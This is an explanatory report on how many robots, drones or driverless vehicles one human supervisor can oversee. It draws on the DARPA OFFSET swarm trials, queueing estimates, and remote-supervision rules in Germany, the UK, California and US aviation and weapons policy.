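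Combining swarm control with objective delegation gives the same robots two sources of commands. The operator draws the drones into a line along the ridge, but the planner, which still has an order to cover the streams first, sends four of them back. The drones could use up their batteries flying between the ridge and the streams. This failure is inferred, but the experiments on neglect benevolence support a related one, in which a command does harm because it arrives before the swarm has settled. A planner can send a command too early just as a person can. Operators can avoid the conflict by giving the swarm only tasks and never steering its members, as Heilemann and colleagues' pilots did.

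Finally, a new objective can change what every machine in a fleet does. When the operator prioritizes the streams over the ridge, ten drones receive new routes within seconds. The operator then approves an earlier request from drone nine to cross a track, but the drone will now cross somewhere else. Adams and colleagues observed how such a change can suddenly increase the work. Launching a prepared plan sent out dozens of vehicles together, many blocked each other, and the commander had to free some of them. The mistaken approval is an inference, and making each request expire when the task behind it changes would prevent it.

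### Why several roles can cost more than their sum

Two roles form one pair, three form three pairs and four form six, so the opportunities for conflict grow faster than the number of roles. The roles also tend to get busy at the same time. Suppose a drone films what may be a person. The operator needs 40 seconds to judge the picture, 10 to order a second view, 15 to close the gap in the search line, 20 to change the priorities and 60 to answer two requests that the new plan causes. This one event creates nearly two and a half minutes of work. Adding up each role's average hourly workload would not reveal this peak.

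Switching between roles also takes time, and a small addition can make the machines wait much longer when the operator is already busy. In this example, the four roles together occupy 70 per cent of the operator's time. If the operator changes role three times a minute and needs three seconds to adjust each time, the total rises to 85 per cent, an increase of about a fifth. If requests arrive at random and take an average of ten seconds to answer, the average wait then more than doubles, from 23 seconds to about a minute.

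Combining roles saves some work. The person who recognised the warm patch already knows where to send a drone and doesn't have to explain it to a colleague. Both commanders in Adams and colleagues' study said that communicating with teammates raised their workload. A second person therefore helps only if they take over more work than the extra communication adds.

### The OFFSET field trials

The strongest evidence about one person with several roles comes from DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. Two development teams took their swarms to mock towns on US Army training grounds. Northrop Grumman's team reported 174 vehicles under one user. The defence contractor Raytheon BBN led the other team, CCAST. Adams and colleagues, who were part of CCAST, measured the workload of its two "swarm commanders" at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

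#### The robots and the interface

The CCAST swarm was made up of small commercial machines, one type of wheeled robot and four types of quadcopter, that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. Their cameras faced forwards, downwards or both. The quadcopters could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. Printed markers around the town represented people, hazards and pieces of information. Some markers could disable a nearby robot by radio, and the robot had to stop its task until a "medic" revived it.

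The commander worked in a closed room and could not see the robots directly. A virtual-reality headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge and move with two hand controllers. Vehicles that shared a task had the same colour. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its type, battery level, radio contact, current task and planned route. Panels at the commander's sides listed the running tasks and the known hazards, and a display in front showed how many vehicles were available.

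*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes how commands reached the vehicles. The team prepared a mission plan in advance and refined it in simulation. During the mission, the commander launched parts of the plan and added new commands, and software called the dispatcher passed both to the vehicles. If the commander ordered surveillance of a building, for example, the dispatcher chose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, unless the commander had named particular ones. In a news release from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments.

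This arrangement combined swarm control, fleet oversight and some objective delegation, but it left out most of the remote sensing. The robots' software recognised the markers easily, and the commander saw an icon instead of a picture. The team had tried live video at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Having to tell people from warm stumps would have given the commander much more work. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition, or even a few video feeds, could raise the workload.

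#### How the researchers estimated workload

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks used these signals to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. The researchers could not measure visual workload, because the headset had no eye tracker and left no room for one, so they used an average value from an existing model. They combined the five components into one score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload, and scores of 25 or less as underload.

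Of 12,181 usable estimates from twelve shifts, 377 (3.1 per cent) reached the overload threshold, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts and underload in none.

| Period | What the commander was doing | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | Sending out as many vehicles as possible in front of visitors, and freeing blocked ones | 16.2% of estimates |
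| 16 November, rest of the shift | Checking the fleet, launching the next phase and giving new tasks | 4.7% of estimates |
| Within that shift, from 10:43 | Working out which vehicles were active, out of action or low on battery | 3 min 35 s without a break |
| 17 November, from 12:44 | Trying to give commands while the network and software kept failing | 4 min 15 s without a break |

The longest overload came while the team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated vehicles. Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 at work, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. Finding out what individual vehicles were doing, or why they did not respond, was apparently harder than giving a large group a task. This fits the conflict between swarm control and fleet oversight.

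Delayed position data added to the problem. One commander recalled that vehicle positions were sometimes at least half a minute out of date and said, "We were flying blind." On another shift, he had to select only simulated drones from an area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing there. Both times, he had to track individual machines through an interface meant for groups.

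#### What "100 robots" means

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", and the trial does show that one trained person can direct about 100 vehicles through a long and difficult exercise, though some of those vehicles were simulated. On 16 November the team planned to use 91 real vehicles, and 74 of them took part in the first 35 minutes. The commander reached a total of 103 different vehicles only after the team added 30 simulated ones. Simulated vehicles were also easier to manage, because they carried out their tasks automatically and never blocked each other.

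The workload scores could be wrong in either direction. A fixed value for visual workload doesn't show when the commander had the most to look at. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which made the estimates of physical workload too high. The noise meter worked only about a fifth of the time in the five shifts with good readings, and the researchers filled the gaps with values drawn at random around the average. They had also trained the neural networks on people supervising a single simulated aircraft. The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, compared with 47 for the estimates.

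Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used the interface for several hours a week, so newcomers would probably find the work harder. Adams and colleagues did not compare the commanders with a larger crew, or test whether the commanders made more mistakes when their estimated workload passed 60. The trial is good evidence that these two people could do the job, but weaker evidence that one commander is the right number.

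### The people around the commander

The CCAST commander was the only person who gave commands to the swarm, but others did much of the supporting work. A colleague ran the dispatcher in a separate area, and a team leader asked for information and gave instructions. Staff outdoors watched for danger, changed batteries and walked through the launch area to revive drones. The experimenter passed on radio messages for the commander.

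The Northrop Grumman team made this division of labour explicit. Taranta and colleagues describe five roles, which emerged over several exercises and reflect how much the team found one person could handle without overload:

- The commander set the aims, made the plan and changed it as the mission went on, without directly commanding vehicles.
- The operator turned the plan into commands for the swarm and reported back what it found.
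- The health engineer watched the network and the individual vehicles, and diagnosed faults from a distance.
- The field operations officer organised launches, recoveries, repairs and safety.
- Field staff carried, repaired and redeployed the vehicles.

At Fort Campbell, four people each held one of the first four roles, alongside eight or nine field staff and a supplier's network engineer. That made 13 or 14 people for the 174 vehicles that one person controlled, or about one for every thirteen vehicles. Taranta and colleagues expect better hardware to reduce the need for field staff.

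The health engineer directly addresses the problem of a group display hiding a faulty robot. The operator could work with a map of the town while the engineer had a list of every vehicle, with its logs, video and the condition of its parts. The software marked a vehicle as out of contact after seven seconds without a signal. The operator could stay in the group view and ask the engineer to investigate an error or command a single vehicle.

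This crew did not test the full combination of roles either. The ground robots could not locate themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly took part in the mission's first phase, deployment and reconnaissance. Taranta and colleagues report that hardware faults and missing automation sometimes prevented the operator from creating new work for the swarm, leaving vehicles idle. They left a full user study for later. Their five roles are based on practical experience, and nobody has shown that five work better than fewer or more.

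### Assigned machines, a shared pool or specialists

Suppose the search grows to 36 drones and three operators. The simplest division gives each operator 12 drones, so each person knows what their own drones have searched and which ones tend to lose contact.

With a shared pool, any free operator takes the next request. NASA has studied this arrangement for civil drones as m:N operation, in which m people are jointly responsible for a larger number N of machines. Pooling greatly shortened the wait in the robotaxi example, but that example assumed that every agent could answer every request equally fast. An operator who has never looked at a given drone must first find out where it is and what it was doing.

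Each of the 36 drones sends a request every ten minutes on average, and an operator familiar with the drone takes 30 seconds to answer.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Time to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve drones each | 45 s | 30 s | 75 s |
| Pool, no extra time to understand the drone | 9 s | 30 s | 39 s |
| Pool, 5 extra seconds | 19 s | 35 s | 54 s |
| Pool, 10 extra seconds | 43 s | 40 s | 83 s |

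An extra ten seconds of reading per request is enough to cancel the benefit of the pool. This may help explain why pairs of operators in Lee and colleagues' search experiment did not benefit from sharing 24 robots. Sharing is more promising for tasks that need no history, such as judging stored pictures.

The operators could instead specialise by role. One judges pictures, one directs the groups and one answers requests, while the incident commander sets the objective. Nobody then has to stop studying a thermal image to approve a landing. But the roles can still conflict, and the conflicts are now between people. The operator judging pictures might want drone seven to circle the ravine just as a colleague moves its group east. A crew can prevent this by letting the picture operator reserve a drone, so that group commands skip it until that operator releases it.

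One specialist can also be overloaded while the others have time to spare. If three specialists are busy 95, 40 and 30 per cent of the time, the crew's average is only 55 per cent, but everything that depends on the busiest person is late. Each specialist should therefore be able to do part of a colleague's job. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in crisis management, argues that responsibility gets lost where people, interfaces and organisations meet. In the forest, the picture specialist may assume that a reported sighting has started a rescue, while the commander waits for a confirmation that nobody knows they have to give.

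#### One shift with two commanders

CCAST tried dividing the work by area on 18 November. Its two commanders split their half of the town into west and east, and each had a headset. They could talk to each other, but neither could see the other's commands until the system issued them.

The commander in the west never reached the overload threshold and said the arrangement lowered his workload. He trusted his colleague to look after the other side and to speak up about anything near the boundary. The commander in the east felt a higher workload because there was more talk in the room and it was sometimes unclear whose command had caused something near the middle. Only the commander in the west had working measurements, the one in the east was also responsible for launching the prepared plans, and the network failed repeatedly. The shift therefore shows that sharing can lower one person's workload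 and raise another's, but not whether it reduced the total.

#### The cost of a handover

An overloaded operator may want to hand some drones to a colleague. If explaining each drone takes both people ten seconds, handing over six takes each of them a minute. If each drone normally takes up a ninth of an operator's time, as in the first fan-out example, the handover then frees two thirds of the first operator's time, and that operator needs another 90 seconds to regain the minute. The handover therefore makes things worse if the busy period lasts only two minutes. Crews should agree on a handover when they see a busy period coming, for instance when smoke is drifting towards six drones.

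An operator's workload may also fall more slowly than the number of drones does. If the lingering workload that Hunt and colleagues reported is real and also occurs in handovers, giving up two of twelve drones will not help much at first.

A handover also needs a clear moment at which authority changes. Otherwise, both operators may think they control drone nine and send it conflicting commands, or each may think the other controls it and leave its next request unanswered. The drone should stay with the first operator until the second confirms the transfer. The confirmation should include open requests and unusual limits, such as a promise to keep clear of a rescue team, because the drone's status display will not show a promise made by radio.

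OFFSET had one unplanned handover. A few minutes into the shift on 15 November, a hardware failure stopped one commander's interface and the other commander took over. Because of the sudden change, the researchers collected no workload data, so the exercise provided no measurements of an unplanned handover.

### Giving one of the roles to software

Software can also take on part of a role. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a planning system that combines a language model with formal rules about the order and timing of tasks. The system reduced the average number of interactions between person and swarm from 3.49 to 0.79. Non-experts needed 48 seconds to make a plan with it and 101 seconds without it, and plan quality improved.

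Fewer interactions clearly help an operator who must also judge images, but they don't show that the operator would notice a bad plan, since someone who has stopped paying attention also interacts less. A better test would give participants a second role, such as searching images, and measure whether they do it better when the software handles the planning.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) tested a similar system for rescue drones. The system cut average mission time by 64.2 per cent compared with writing the mission code by hand. People who planned by hand became tired and left gaps in the area they covered. When people reviewed the software's plans and gave brief corrections, the software produced a successful new plan in 97 per cent of the cases they flagged. That figure excludes bad plans that nobody flagged, and an operator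 with three other roles would probably miss more of them. The paper describes human oversight as indispensable where conditions change unpredictably.

### Recent claims about one operator and many drones

Ukrainian forces have used small swarms under one operator in the war with Russia. Unlike the tests in mock towns, this is evidence from real conditions, but only for small numbers of drones. China claims to have a system that controls 96 drones, but no independent observer has verified the claim.

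The number 96 is plausible in itself, since OFFSET showed in 2021 that one person could give commands to more vehicles than that. The roles that the operator of the Chinese system holds remain unknown. The claim would be more informative if it included the size of the whole crew, the number of drones that lost contact and how long the operator took to notice.

Numbers are even higher in simulations. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe software from their company, MSBAI, that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft under human supervision. A simulation can test whether the software scales. But the OFFSET commanders had the most difficulty with failing networks, outdated positions and unresponsive vehicles, which a simulation includes only if its designers add them.

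## What the law asks of remote supervisors

Whether one person may supervise 12 drones or 200 depends on the law as well as the technology. A law can specify who must be reachable, how quickly they must respond, what training they need, how many machines they may supervise, and who is liable if something goes wrong. Most laws specify only some of these and leave the rest to the company. They often use "operator" to mean the company that runs the machines, not the person supervising them.

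| Rules for road vehicles | Who must be reachable | How fast | Training | Vehicles per person | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, technical supervisor | A person who can approve manoeuvres or switch off the driving function | No limit in seconds | Technical qualification | No fixed number | The vehicle's keeper, through insurance |
| Germany, remote driver | The driver, for the whole drive | 0.2 seconds, or a lower speed | Eleven subjects | One | The driver, whom the keeper's insurance must cover |
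| United Kingdom, no user in charge | A licensed company | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | The insurer pays victims; the company faces penalties |
| California | Remote staff, and a hotline for emergency services | 30 seconds for emergency calls | Separate certification for each remote-driving task | No ratio for remote drivers | The manufacturer receives notices of traffic violations |

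### Germany and the United Kingdom

German law distinguishes supervising a driverless vehicle from driving one remotely. The role of technical supervisor was created by a law on autonomous driving that took effect in July 2021 and an operating ordinance that completed it in July 2022, according to Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024). The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch off its driving function. The supervisor doesn't count as the driver and need not watch continuously, because the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Once the vehicle has stopped, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take any steps road safety requires.

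Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), an ordinance in force since 1 December 2025, imposes much stricter duties on remote drivers. They are legally the drivers while they control the vehicle or should be controlling it. They may drive only one vehicle at a time and must be in Germany. They must be at least 21, have held the right licence continuously for three years, and work for the vehicle's keeper. Their training must cover the causes of delay, motion sickness from screens, workload and situation awareness, but the list of subjects includes no minimum number of hours.

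The ordinance also sets a limit for delay. The time from camera to screen and the time from control to vehicle may together reach 0.2 seconds. If the delay grows beyond that, the driver has to slow down until the car covers no more ground during the delay than it did before:

permitted speed = current speed × 0.2 / delay in seconds

A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour must slow to 40 if the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, and to 33 at 0.3 seconds, roughly the average 4G delay that Kamtam and colleagues reported. At 0.7 seconds, the delay in Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' slowest condition, the limit would be 14 kilometres per hour, well below the roughly 20 that people chose in that simulator. The formula therefore restricts speed strictly when delays are long. It does less to address fluctuating delays, although the control station has to display the current delay and warn the driver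 when it passes 0.2 seconds.

GDV, the German insurers' association, criticised the 2024 draft for setting very few requirements for the control station's interface and ergonomics. The objection is serious because a badly arranged display can delay a driver by much more than 0.2 seconds. But the ordinance is a trial that ends on 30 November 2030, and each keeper must commission independent research into the effects on traffic and on the remote driver, and into whether the requirements make sense. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration.

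Fire brigades, police and disaster-relief services are exempt where their public duties require it. A German fire service could therefore send a remotely driven vehicle into the burnt forest without meeting every requirement, although smoke and a weak radio link would make driving harder there than on a city street.

When nobody in a vehicle is in charge of it, the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the main responsibility to a company, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", which has to detect problems during the journey and respond to them. Injured people can claim from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 act, without first having to show whether the software or a remote employee was at fault. The operator can face financial penalties or lose its licence. The 2024 act leaves staffing, training and response times to regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to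 have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

### California's rules and the federal gap

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, as the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote assistant as someone who gives a vehicle information, advice or revised goals, while a remote driver performs all or part of the driving in real time.

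Because this definition includes the words "or part", an agent who used Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder would arguably be a remote driver and need the permit for that role. Remote drivers must have held a licence for three years, with no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten. They need separate certification for each type of task, and the company has to assess the risk of fatigue. California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.8* (2025) extended the requirements for remote staff from test vehicles to commercial services.

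California requires companies that run driverless vehicles to state the average and maximum delay between vehicle and remote assistant, describe response times, and explain how they tested that the operation copes with such delays. It does not set a maximum delay. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so the department wants each company to set out the standards and methods it used. Companies must describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but need not submit all of that evidence. This approach avoids a fixed limit that might suit one vehicle and not another, but it also means that the department has to recognise a weak argument, possibly from a summary.

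The duties to emergency services are more specific. The California Legislature's *AB1777* provided for a dedicated telephone line and a two-way voice link in each vehicle, so that firefighters beside a stalled car can speak to a remote human. Digital Policy Alert records that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Companies have 30 seconds to respond to a first responder's call, according to the trade publication CDLLife. During the earlier San Francisco blackout, one such call was on hold for 53 minutes.

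Police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. The company that trained the remote agent, wrote the software and chose the staffing must therefore be the first to explain what happened. The notice does not settle who pays for an injury or whether a careless remote agent is also liable.

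No US federal standard covers remote assistance. In letters to the companies in February, Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out that no rule limits the delay between vehicle and agent, and that only Florida requires remote staff to be in the United States. The office compared these agents with aircraft dispatchers, who also work remotely but in a regulated profession, and added that no federal or state law explicitly requires remote staff to be sober. California's April rules partly address this by requiring remote drivers of heavy trucks to take part in drug and alcohol testing.

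On 31 March 2026 Senator Markey asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate the industry's remote assistance, and Axios reported that he was also working on a bill. The regulator can already pursue individual faults, as it did after Waymo's cars passed school buses. But a recall comes after a fault appears, whereas a standard could require minimum training before the service starts.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

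Most commercial drones in the United States fly under the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107. As CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, a pilot or a chain of observers must keep each drone in view unless the agency grants an individual waiver. Part 107 also normally limits a pilot to one drone at a time. The twelve-drone forest search would need exceptions to both rules.

On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, and in January 2026 it reopened the proposal for comments. An executive order had set a deadline of 2 April 2026 for the final rule (DLA Piper, 2025, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*), but the agency missed it. On 10 July it sent a final version to the White House for review (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The text was not yet public, and its details may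 differ from the proposal.

The proposal would move responsibility from the pilot to the company. *New FAA Regulations*, a guide by the training firm Drone U, describes two posts. An operations supervisor has final authority over the safety of the whole fleet and needs training or experience, but no specific FAA certificate. A flight coordinator provides tactical oversight, though according to the drone company SkyTrade, a flight needs one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require it. Companies would design their own training, keep records of it and make sure staff are fit for duty.

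Under this approach, the number of drones one person may oversee depends largely on how the system works. If the drones avoid each other, choose landing sites and return home without help, one supervisor might be responsible for a large fleet without watching each flight. This suits delegated objectives, where the person sets limits in advance. The weakness is that the manufacturer writes the instructions and can sell more drones if they need fewer staff. Independently testing those instructions with several drones failing at once would therefore matter more than checking any single drone.

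### Human judgement over weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the original 2012 directive, and the January 2023 revision kept it. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and it covers weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves while a person watches and can stop them.

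What is appropriate depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. A ship's defence against incoming missiles must respond within seconds, while an attack on a building may allow hours for checking who is inside. The flexible wording covers both cases, but leaves unclear whether one person may supervise twenty armed drones. If an operator needs 28 seconds to get a command to a drone, as in the power-line example, they could not stop an attack that starts after ten. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and, for many autonomous weapons, senior approval. Compliance with these requirements is easier to check than whether human control is "appropriate".

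### Meaningful human control

Advocates of "meaningful human control" want to specify what supervisors need for their control to be more than nominal. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, the November 2026 report on swarms in crisis management, collects several versions of this idea. One, by Sterz and colleagues, requires supervisors to have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Supervisors also need enough time to use that power.

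Another version, by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, sets two conditions for the whole system:

- Tracking means that the machines respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons behind the mission. Drones that keep searching a square kilometre after the hiker has walked out of it fail this condition, even if the operator has a working stop button.
- Tracing means that at least one person who designed or used the system understood what it could do and can answer for its effects. A search fails this condition if nobody in the crew or at the manufacturer knows why the planner left out the streams.

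Neither condition requires a person to steer every drone. Software can map the forest and assign each drone a strip to search, while people decide whom to rescue first, what risks rescuers may take and when to make an exception. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* adds that people must be able to challenge the system, including the people it searches for. A family who told the crew where a missing hiker liked to camp should be able to find out whether anyone searched there.

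The EU AI Act classifies systems for emergency dispatch and triage as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

#### The moral crumple zone

A rule that merely requires a human supervisor can make matters worse. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also cites Ben Green's warning that such rules can encourage people to approve whatever the machine proposes, while designers and institutions escape responsibility.

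This could happen in the power-line example. Investigators would find a log with the operator's name, a picture of the pylon that appeared in time and no command to climb. They could easily conclude that the operator had been careless, although even an attentive operator supervising twelve drones without an alarm would be too late in nearly a quarter of cases. The school-bus case in Austin carries a similar risk if investigators stop at the agent's wrong answer and do not ask how the company posed the question.

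A remote driver in Germany is less exposed to this problem than a fleet supervisor, because someone driving one vehicle over a fast link has real control. The keeper must also store data about the drive, which can help show whether the link or the driver failed. Insurance covers the driver's liability for damage, but the driver can still be prosecuted.

#### Why a named person can still help

The reply to this criticism is that responsibility applies across many missions, as well as at the moment of an accident. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares responsible action to taking part in traffic. People are responsible on the road, even though they do not consciously control everything they do there, because they can recognise good reasons, respond to them in their role and learn from praise, blame and correction. An operator who knows that a colleague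 will review the search afterwards has a reason to record doubts, question an odd plan and ask for help before getting overloaded.

Reviews improve conduct only if they treat different failures differently. Sie distinguishes people who were overloaded or lacked the skill, people who culpably broke a rule, and people who reasonably disagreed with the rule. An operator who missed a pylon while answering four other requests needs fewer drones or an alarm. An operator who switched off an alarm to avoid being disturbed may deserve a penalty. If reviewers punish every crash but never an unnecessary stop, operators will learn to stop the drones too often.

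The case for a named person is plausible, but *Crisis Governance at the Joints* is a selective survey of the literature and presents its recommendations as working hypotheses. Showing how much such reviews improve supervision would require comparing crews with and without them. The argument is strongest for decisions a person has time to make. A commander who would be named might reconsider assigning twelve drones to one operator, but naming the operator does not shorten the 28 seconds.

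Responsibility should therefore match each person's actual power, as *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also recommends. In the forest, the interface designer would answer for a map that shows unviewed footage as searched ground, and the operator for ignoring a clear alarm. The commander would answer for the mission's limits and the number of drones, and the fire service for training. A written list of these duties cannot prevent every dispute, but it makes it harder for the others to shift their blame to the operator.

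### Fixed ratios or performance requirements

Legislators who want a fleet to have enough supervisors can limit the number of machines per person or set a standard the service must meet. The main advantage of a limit is that an inspector can check it by counting. It also applies from the first day, before a company has any records, and stops managers from adding vehicles whenever the staff seem to be coping. It works best when the task needs continuous attention. Germany's limit of one car per remote driver needs no further measurement to justify it, because nobody can safely drive two cars through traffic at once.

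For remote assistance, the number of vehicles per agent is debatable because it depends on whether parked cars are included. More importantly, a ratio ignores how often the vehicles need help. Suppose the law allows up to 50 vehicles per agent, and two companies each have 1,000 vehicles. Company A's vehicles each send one request an hour, which takes a minute to answer, and its 20 agents cope well. Company B's vehicles each send three such requests an hour, which is work for 50 agents. It has 40, so its queue keeps growing even though it has twice the staff the law requires.

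Company B would fail a performance requirement. If the law required an answer within 30 seconds for 99 per cent of requests, Company A would fail too, because standard queueing theory implies that it would answer only about 94 per cent in time. Three more agents would raise that above 99 per cent. Company A could also comply by improving its software so that the vehicles need less help, which a fixed ratio would give it no incentive to do.

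But companies can meet such a target in harmful ways. Agents under time pressure may answer before they understand the situation. A company can also program its vehicles to ask for help less often, which is an improvement only if the vehicles handle those situations safely by themselves. The regulator would have to measure wrong answers and unsafe decisions as well as speed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 answers is wrong, an auditor would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors. The robotaxi companies have so far refused to publish even how often their agents help.

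Performance on an ordinary day is also a poor guide to performance in an emergency. With three extra agents, Company A would meet the 30-second target until a power cut tripled its requests, and then cars would wait many minutes for an answer. A staffing ratio strict enough for that day would require about 60 agents all year, most of them with little to do. A better requirement is a regular surge test, in which the company shows that it can answer three times the usual number of requests, reduce them, or get its vehicles off the road before they block it.

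California could already enforce such a test, because the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, area and speed when public safety requires it. The DMV could let a fleet grow only after the company passes. For a new service with no records, a temporary ratio is easier to enforce, and the regulator could relax it once there are enough checked answers to judge.
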